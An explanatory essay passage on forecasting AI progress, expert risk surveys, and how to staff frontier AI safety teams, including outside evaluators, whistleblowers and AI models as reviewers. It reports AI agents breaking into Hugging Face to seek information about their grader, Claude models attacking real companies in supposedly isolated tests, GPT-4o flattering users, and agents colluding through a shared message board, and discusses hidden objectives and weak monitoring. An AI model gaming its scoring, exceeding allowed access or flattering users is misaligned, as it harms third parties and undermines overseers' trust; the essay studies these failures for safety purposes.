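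In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about the AI benchmarks and less accurate about climate technology. Their better record on the benchmarks could reflect real knowledge or just a tendency to expect fast change. Similarly, the raters who flagged more of a chatbot's conversations as harmful may have noticed more harm or may have been stricter.

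Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-range views to trust, but the most and least accurate participants gave similar estimates of the risks by 2100. The early results therefore can't show whether the AI specialists or the superforecasters are right about catastrophe.

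### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

A more recent comparison found a similar pattern in who expected fast progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

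Todd, a writer on AI, made the same mistake. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking) by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company leaders' hype. He now thinks he underestimated the rate of progress, because the abilities he projected for the end of 2026 were too modest.

Company leaders have reasons to predict fast progress whether or not they expect it, because such predictions attract investors and staff. They also see their own unreleased models. Both this incentive and this access may partly explain why their forecasts have been accurate over the past 18 months. If progress had been slower, the same forecasts would have looked like salesmanship.

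All these scores measure how well people predicted the pace of progress, not safety failures. Someone may correctly expect AI agents to become skilled hackers by 2026 but never consider that a test environment might let the agents reach the internet. Pace still matters to a safety team, because the team may postpone work on a danger it expects in 2030. A team made up only of people who think like the superforecasters would probably have started late. Employees of a frontier company are less likely to underestimate the pace, though they may need outsiders for other reasons.

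### What 272 AI risk specialists rank highest

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which researchers poll experts repeatedly and show them everyone's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and participants estimated how likely each one they knew about was to cause different levels of harm within five years.

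Three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. They were dangerous capabilities (such as deception or the ability to hack), competition between developers or states, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. If companies and governments continued as they were, the panel estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and a 12.8% chance that false information would. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a comparable political collapse, which is a much lower threshold than the tournament's.

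The gaps between the top five are too small to support a strict ranking. The panel also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and all 24 at least 5% even if organisations took sensible, affordable precautions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

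About 26% of the panel were women and 68% were men. Of those who gave their region, 43% lived in North America, 36% lived in Europe, and only two people lived in Africa. Nine participants, or 4% of those who named their type of employer, worked at a frontier AI company. The results therefore come mainly from people at universities and other research organisations who study these companies from outside.

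The published ratings combine all participants, so they don't show whether women, employees of frontier companies or people outside the West saw different dangers. Some of these groups would also be too small to compare within a single area of expertise. For example, 84 participants claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and if 4% of them worked at frontier companies, that would be about three people.

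The closest comparison between groups is between specialists and everyone else. Only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, but all 272 respondents chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by concentration of power at 23.5% and large-scale disinformation at 22.1%. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth among these concerns, but specialists in that risk ranked it 20th for severity. Non-specialists may see a danger that the specialists underrate, or they may be reacting to news stories. The two questions also differ, because people can worry about a harm that is unlikely to kill a million people.

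The 272 participants chose from a list of risks drawn from 74 earlier classifications, so a danger missing from all 74 could not appear in the results, even if many participants had thought of it. The list did include possible harm to AI systems themselves, but the rating scale covered only harm to people, property and the environment. Many participants found the scale hard to apply in this case, and Saeri and colleagues left that risk out of their main charts.

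### Two communities that seldom write together

The best-known division among people who study the harms of AI is between AI safety and AI ethics. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026), AI safety formed in the mid-2010s around the problem of making systems do what people intend, and drew on older arguments that a very capable AI might threaten humanity's existence. AI ethics came out of research into the social effects of algorithms, and grew as systems already in use began to harm people. Critics of the safety community say that its links to effective altruism have made its members think alike and kept others out.

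In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Roytburg and Miller measured the division by examining co-authorship on 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one community, and about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. When they removed a small number of the connecting authors from the network, the separation grew sharply.

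The 80% is more striking if the two communities are similar in size. If they were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, half of all collaborations would stay within one community. If one were four times as large as the other, 68% would. Co-authorship also doesn't show what people read, and a safety researcher may know the ethics literature well without having written with anyone from that field.

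Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from both traditions and interviewed 17 of them. Researchers with a technical background tended to collaborate less across disciplines and to value studies of human participants less. That preference could affect which failures they notice. A tester who checks a chatbot's answers to a fixed set of questions is unlikely to discover a harm that develops over weeks of conversation with a lonely user. Most respondents came through a conference meant to bring the two communities together, so the division may be deeper among people who don't attend such events.

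Knowledge of safety concepts also varies among AI experts in general. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 of them and found two broad outlooks, one that treats AI as a tool people can control and one that treats it as an agent they may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. An expert who doesn't know the term can still worry about a model that resists being switched off, but is less likely to think of testing for it.

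The separation between the two communities may help them anticipate more failures overall, because researchers who read different work are less likely to share blind spots. But someone has to combine their findings, and few people are in a position to do that.

### Two early lists of predictions

Comparing a prominent early paper from each community with later events suggests how their foresight differed. The comparison is an illustration rather than a test, because both papers are famous partly for having proved relevant.

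In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues described five ways an AI system might cause accidents, using a cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase because its instructions didn't mention vases. It might game its reward, for instance by switching off its camera so that it sees no mess. People might be unable to check its work often enough. It might try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Finally, behavior it learned in an office might be unsafe in a factory.

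In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues warned about the energy needed to train large language models, and about training text from the internet that over-represents some people's views and passes on prejudice. They also warned that readers would mistake fluent text for meaningful text, that extremists could use the models to produce propaganda, and that people could extract private information from the models.

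| What happened by 2026 | *Concrete Problems* (2016) | *Stochastic Parrots* (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, mostly seeking information about the program that would score them | Yes, as gaming a reward | No |
| Anthropic's Claude attacked real companies during what its instructions described as an exercise | Partly, as unsafe behaviour in an unfamiliar setting | No |
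| An update to GPT-4o flattered users and validated their doubts | Partly, as a flawed reward | Partly, as misplaced trust in fluent text |
| AI systems discriminated against people and exposed private information | Mentioned as a subject for other researchers | Yes |
| Criminals used cloned voices and faked video for fraud | Mentioned only as misuse in general | Partly, but only for text |
| Hundreds of agents cooperated through a message board they had set up themselves | No | No |
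| People came to depend emotionally on chatbots | No | No |

Each paper did best on its own community's concerns. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) came fairly close on reward gaming, since it described a system that interferes with how people measure its success. OpenAI partly blamed GPT-4o's flattery on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is the kind of imperfect reward that Amodei and colleagues described in the 2016 paper, though they did not suggest that it might lead to flattery.

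Each group's view of AI may also have limited the failures it predicted. Bender and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. A reader who accepted this description would have little reason to expect such a system to plan a break-in. Amodei and colleagues mostly imagined one machine doing a physical task, which left out agents that help one another and millions of people confiding in a chatbot.

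Amodei and Olah later helped to found Anthropic, whose Claude models attacked real companies in tests that Anthropic believed were isolated. The company's leaders had described the general problem ten years earlier, but this did not prevent the failure, and the team still needed someone to check that the tests were isolated.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Broad categories such as "unsafe behaviour in an unfamiliar setting" can fit many events, so a person looking for matches will usually find some. Several of the failures in the table come from AI companies' own disclosures, which probably favours the paper about technical faults. Each paper represents only a handful of people from its community, and neither was meant to list every danger.

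A better test would use many papers from each tradition. Researchers could remove the names, mix descriptions of real failures with equally plausible invented ones, and ask judges who don't know the history to match the predictions to the failures. A paper whose predictions fit the invented failures as well as the real ones would not be evidence of foresight.

The combined list of 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues used in September 2025 included both failures that the two early papers missed. It had a category for overreliance and one for "multi-agent risks", which includes AI systems colluding with one another. The list came out before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the multi-agent category was too general for OpenAI's staff to know from it where to look. Someone still had to turn it into a specific check, such as whether agents that were supposed to work separately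 could leave messages on a shared server.

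## Staffing frontier safety teams

Somebody has to turn a general worry into a specific check, and a manager can make that more likely by hiring the right person. Hiring the candidate who would find the most problems working alone can be a mistake, because that candidate may miss the same problems as the rest of the team, as the formula for overlapping errors shows.

### The third reviewer

Suppose a team has two reviewers of the same type, who each miss 70% of one class of failures and 10% of another, equally common class. Together they miss 49% of the first class and 1% of the second, so nearly all the failures they miss are in the first class.

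The manager can hire one more person to join the two As. One candidate is a third A. The other used to investigate bank fraud and knows little about AI, and she misses 50% of failures in the first class and 90% in the second. In a trial with 100 planted failures, half from each class, the A would find 60 and she would find 30. Yet the team would miss 17.2% of failures with a third A and 12.7% with the fraud investigator. Her weakness on the second class matters little because the two As already find 99% of those failures.

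| Third reviewer | Misses alone | Team misses if one warning is enough | Team misses if two people must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another A | 40% | 17.2% | 40.6% |
| Fraud investigator | 70% | 12.7% | 43.6% |
| Type B, the reverse of A | 40% | 2.8% | 33.4% |
| Type C, who misses 60% and 95% | 77.5% | 15.2% | 46.2% |

A candidate's value depends on who is already on the team. An A and a C do slightly worse as a pair than two As, but a C is a better third member than another A.

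The investigator's advantage depends heavily on reporting, though. If the team looks into a failure only when two people report it, a third A is the better hire, because the investigator's colleagues will seldom have seen what she saw. Her advantage also disappears if she reports only 60% of what she notices while the As report everything, since the team then misses 17.6% of failures. She remains the better hire even if the first class is less common than it is here, as long as it makes up more than about 7.5% of all failures.

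The arithmetic is certain, but whether real candidates differ in this way has to be tested. The evidence that they do is strongest for people who work by different methods, as in the railway and nuclear software experiments. It is weaker for people from different professions, because the Microsoft experiment did not show that they find different defects. There is little evidence for gender and ethnicity, except where a failure mainly harms one group.

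### Measuring what a team misses

In practice, managers don't know their reviewers' miss rates, but they can learn something about them from a log. Each reviewer writes down every suspected problem before discussing it with anyone, and someone later marks which ones were real. If one reviewer finds 20 real problems, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the team would have missed 5 problems without the second reviewer.

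The team can use the same log to estimate how many problems nobody found, with a method called capture–recapture that ecologists developed to count animals. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. In the team's log, the second reviewer's list serves as the second catch. The first reviewer had already found 10 of its 15 problems, or two-thirds. If she found two-thirds of all the problems, her 20 imply a total of 30. Together the two found 25, so about 5 remain.

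This works only if the reviewers' misses are independent. If two As look for 100 failures, half from each class, each will find about 60, with 45 in common. The formula then gives an estimate of 60 × 60 / 45, or 80 failures in all. The As have found 75, so they would conclude that 5 remain when 25 actually do. The estimate is too low because reviewers who share a blind spot find many of the same failures, and a large overlap lowers the estimate. For an A and a B, the estimate is too high. They have only 27 finds in common, which gives an estimate of 133 failures, so they would look for problems that don't exist, though this is a less serious mistake for a safety team.

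Software engineers have used capture–recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects an inspection missed. In 2000 Lionel Briand and colleagues compared several versions of the method and found that none was accurate with too few inspectors, and that the estimates could be substantially too low. They recommended versions that account for some defects being harder to find than others. A team with two or three reviewers should probably treat the estimate as a minimum, so an estimate of zero unfound problems is a poor reason to stop looking.

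Planting faults in a model and having teams look for them gives firmer evidence of whether team composition matters. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported training a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenging four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had much less access to the model and its training data, did not. The exercise can't show whether composition mattered, because there were only four teams and their access was unequal. But a company that repeated it with teams of different composition would get the kind of data that research on diversity mostly lacks.

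A manager could use the log to decide whom to hire or what training to buy. Using it to set bonuses would be riskier, since reviewers would then have a reason to keep leads to themselves.

### Substitutes for hiring

Hiring takes months, but a company may get some of the benefit by changing how its existing staff work. The best-supported change is to have people work separately before they pool their findings, because meetings produce few new findings and tend to neglect what only one member knows. A safety team could ask each member to list threats before seeing anyone else's list. This takes little effort, but it can only preserve differences the members already have, so three As who work separately still miss 34% of the first class.

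A premortem is an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. In the version that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, members spend a few minutes alone writing down reasons, then take turns reading them out. For a model release, the leader might announce that it is six months later and the model has caused a serious incident. Members who would otherwise hesitate to criticise the plan are then expected to do so.

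There is less evidence for premortems than their popularity suggests. Advocates often cite a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington to claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying its causes. The researchers found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain, but they did not test whether the reasons were right. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did. This may help an overconfident team, but doubting a plan is easier than identifying what will go wrong with it. A team that has never considered agents leaving messages for one another is unlikely to imagine those messages causing a disaster.

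A team that lacks specific knowledge can bring in a temporary expert. A company might hire a fraud investigator for two weeks before each release instead of employing her all year. Nobody seems to have compared temporary experts with permanent ones, so the evidence is indirect. Reviewers who merely played different roles found much the same defects, which favours bringing in somebody who has done the job. But strangers were worse than acquaintances at pooling clues, so an expert who arrives on the morning of the review may have little influence. She would probably do more good if she met the team beforehand and gave her findings in writing to a member responsible for answering them.

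### Outside evaluators

A company can also bring in a whole team from outside. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access like that of its own employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need to be skilled at assessing frontier models and to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, whose staff know what a break-in by AI agents looks like to the victim.

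Five days later METR published a review it had begun under older, narrower terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report on the danger that its models might pursue aims nobody intended. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from such misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

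The two teams' verdicts agree, but the difference in their reasons matters more, because a conclusion that depends on the models' limits will become less reliable as the models improve. METR has repeatedly qualified Anthropic's conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

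Such reviews are better at finding weak arguments than missing threats. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "threat modeling is sufficient" among its claims. Reviewers who have only the company's document can check the reasoning about each threat, but they must think of any omitted threats themselves, much as red teamers do when they all start from one list.

Outsiders can help just by asking to see material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for break-ins by its Claude models, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts from machines with internet access. Staff came across the transcripts while collecting material to share with METR, and then found the fourth break-in.

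Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for its role. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges contends that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

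Social ties raise two concerns. Evaluators might hesitate to report what they find about friends. Even completely honest evaluators might overlook what their friends overlook, because they read the same papers and discuss the same threats. Equity rules and contracts address only the first concern. METR may therefore share some of the blind spots of Anthropic's staff, while specialists in biology or network security might share fewer.

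Readers outside the company can seldom check either possibility. Anthropic had the right to remove material from METR's October review and didn't use it. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) adds that the science of whether people could lose control of AI is too young for auditing in the usual sense. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the available tests. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgment, which makes their mix of backgrounds more important.

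The record reasonably supports using outside evaluators. They have changed what the public knows about a company's safety case, and preparing for their evaluations exposed a real incident. But no one has compared similar companies with and without outside evaluators.

### Protecting people who object

Evaluators depend on staff who will talk to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals were public by 2 October, when Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

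A week later OpenAI gave its account, which ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported alongside the researchers' own. The company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not describe the violations in detail.

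Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

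Both accounts could be partly true. Outside evaluation requires companies to share secrets with people they don't control, so companies need rules for sharing them. A safety researcher can break those rules, but an employee can also exceed a vague limit while doing an assigned job. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge which happened here without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed.

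Their colleagues also have to decide how freely to speak without that knowledge. Someone hired for an unusual perspective may be especially cautious because she has fewer allies who share it. The fraud investigator was worth hiring only if she reported most of what she noticed.

A company could reduce uncertainty by writing down in advance what staff may tell an evaluator, and by having someone outside the management line review any proposed dismissal of safety staff. It could also record each formal objection and the reply to it. OpenAI's managers released a GPT-4o update after hearing that the model felt "slightly off", and having to reply in writing would at least have forced them to say why. The evidence that teams do better when people feel safe speaking up comes mostly from surveys, so it shows an association but doesn't establish the cause.

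Legal protection covers only some of these conversations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, bars developers from punishing employees who assess catastrophic risks if those employees report a serious danger to the authorities, or to someone in the company with the power to investigate or fix it. The law's protection does not extend to reports made to private evaluators such as METR.

### AI models as team members

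AI models don't tire, and a company can add a hundred of them to a team overnight. But copies of one model are identical reviewers, and even different models may make similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and the most accurate models tended to make similar errors even across companies.

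In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Their measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. AI models used as judges also tended to favour models that resembled them. Such a judge could overlook the failures it is prone to itself. Companies have replaced the models in both studies, but the coding agents that Ron and colleagues tested in 2026 came from different companies and still made the same geometry mistake.

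Anthropic's Risk Report assesses the risks from Claude's possible misalignment and includes Claude's review of that assessment. Claude might spot an error in the reasoning, and asking takes little effort. A criticism from Claude would deserve attention, but its approval is weak evidence, because a model hiding something would have reason to approve.

People and AI models may be less likely to make the same mistakes. In *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (Caraeni, Shick and Lan, 2026), three teams of six at a web agency each built the same landing page for a client over six weeks. For one team, Claude did all the planning, including listing the risks, and the people carried out its plan. A second team planned without AI. For the third, Claude drafted the plan and a list of risks, and the people then had to meet to find risks Claude had missed.

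| | Claude alone | People alone | People with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks written down in advance | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| Risks that surfaced without warning | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Share of all risks written down | 36% | 79% | 87% |
| Planning time (hours) | 0.4 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

Claude working alone missed every risk specific to the client's situation. One of these, a clash between two pieces of design software, took 7.2 hours to repair. The people working with Claude found old styling rules hidden in the client's template that neither of the other teams had noticed.

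Caraeni and colleagues conclude that people and Claude together find risks that neither would find alone. But the team with Claude found only two more risks than the team without it, and with one team in each condition, a single observant developer could account for the difference. The researchers also designed the third team's procedure after seeing how the first two had done. The total of 13 doesn't show that working together beat working separately, because merging Claude's 4 risks with the human team's 11 would give between 11 and 15, depending on how many appeared on both lists. The study is better evidence against letting AI write the whole risk list, because Claude found far fewer risks than the human team and missed the kind that requires knowing the customer.

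Companies also build teams entirely out of AI agents, and warnings can get lost in those teams much as they do among people. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had Claude models write software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, software written by a team of nine agents caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than software written by one agent. The gap was about 35 points with two older models and 5 points or less with the two weakest.

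In the teams, a manager agent divided the job among eight coders. The coders were less likely than a lone agent to test the whole program, to notice that it missed sick patients, or to fix the problem when they saw it. Across the models, a lone agent caught about 24 points more of the cases than a team, and the difference fell to 4 points when the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. Having the coders review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions stressed safety.

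The most effective remedy was for the manager to write down safety requirements for the whole program and make one coder responsible for meeting them, with power to change any file. This brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent on every model. Naming a lead without the document also helped on average, but unevenly. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the combination of document and lead worked on all but one model, although a loss of responsibility explained less of the original gap.

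Every agent on a team was a copy of the same model, so the lead added no knowledge. Srinivasan and colleagues' evidence is therefore about the later steps, from noticing a problem to acting on it. They tested only Claude models, and they borrowed the idea of diffused responsibility from research on people, who may respond differently to being put in charge. Still, the engineers who assessed the foam strike on Columbia had no leader in the shuttle programme. Hiring a more varied safety team may do little to change what a company releases if nobody is responsible for acting on the team's warnings.

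### When a similar team is the better choice

Frontier safety teams need some kinds of knowledge that few people have. At least one member must understand how training shapes a model's behaviour, or the team can't tell a hidden ability from a badly designed test. In the example, three fraud investigators would miss 42.7% of the failures, while three As would miss 17.2%. The investigator is valuable because the team already has As, so a new team should secure its core expertise before it looks for people with different backgrounds.

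Confidentiality favours a small team. If each person with access to a dangerous finding has a 1% chance a year of leaking it, the annual chance of a leak is about 5% with 5 people and about 18% with 20. The risk of leaks is a reason to choose people with similar backgrounds only when vetting someone from an unfamiliar background takes longer, or when managers trust former colleagues more readily. A company can limit the risk by giving an outside specialist one narrow question and only the material she needs to answer it.

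Similar people may also work faster because they share a vocabulary and don't have to explain basic terms, such as "sandbox", in an emergency. But much of this benefit may come from familiarity, which people from different professions can gain by working together. A small, well-rehearsed incident-response team could still include both a security engineer and someone who studies how models behave.

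The case based on trust is harder to assess. Demographically mixed teams do tend to split into subgroups more often, and friction is associated with worse results. But people can underrate the work they do with an outsider, as the fraternity members did. A manager should therefore give more weight to evidence of lost time or withheld information than to a team's feeling that a newcomer has made meetings awkward.

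### What employment law allows

Employers may hire for knowledge, but the law sharply limits choosing people for their demographic traits. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to refuse someone a job because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It makes a narrow exception when religion, sex or national origin is a genuine qualification for the job, but not for race. A belief that women would notice different failures is very unlikely to qualify for this exception.

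The Supreme Court allowed some voluntary preference plans in 1979 and 1987, but only temporary ones that corrected a clear imbalance in jobs that had traditionally excluded a group. The coverage argument relies on usefulness rather than on remedying past exclusion, and courts have been less receptive to it. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled against a New Jersey school board that had laid off a White teacher instead of an equally senior Black colleague to keep a department diverse. In March 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, advised that a general business interest in diversity, including its perceived operational benefits, had never been enough to justify decisions based on race. That June the Supreme Court ruled that members of majority groups need no extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim. A man rejected because a company wanted a woman's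 perspective could therefore sue on the same terms as a woman rejected because it wanted a man's.

European Union law is slightly more permissive. Its directives ban discrimination in hiring by sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but let countries make an exception where a trait is a genuine and decisive job requirement. Unlike the American exception, this one can extend to race. Countries may also permit positive action to offset disadvantage. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a German rule that favoured women over equally qualified men in grades where women were under-represented, as long as employers considered each man's individual circumstances. In 2000 it rejected a Swedish rule that could put a sufficiently qualified woman ahead of a better-qualified man. What a company may do depends on how its country has used these powers.

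An employer in the US or Europe may choose the fraud investigator over a reviewer with a higher trial score because she knows how fraudsters work. Choosing her because she is a woman would break US law and would probably fail under the European rulings too. The employer may also ask for a language, years on a hospital ward or experience of designing products with deaf people, if the job genuinely requires it, but must consider anyone who has that experience.

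Using freelancers doesn't remove the legal problem in the United States, where a separate law bars racial discrimination in private contracts. A company that recruits only Black testers to probe a chatbot for racism would take a legal risk for an uncertain benefit, since matching testers to the target group made no significant difference to how often their attacks succeeded. Inviting testers of any background to propose their own lists of groups and stereotypes avoids that risk, and lived experience seems most likely to help at that stage.
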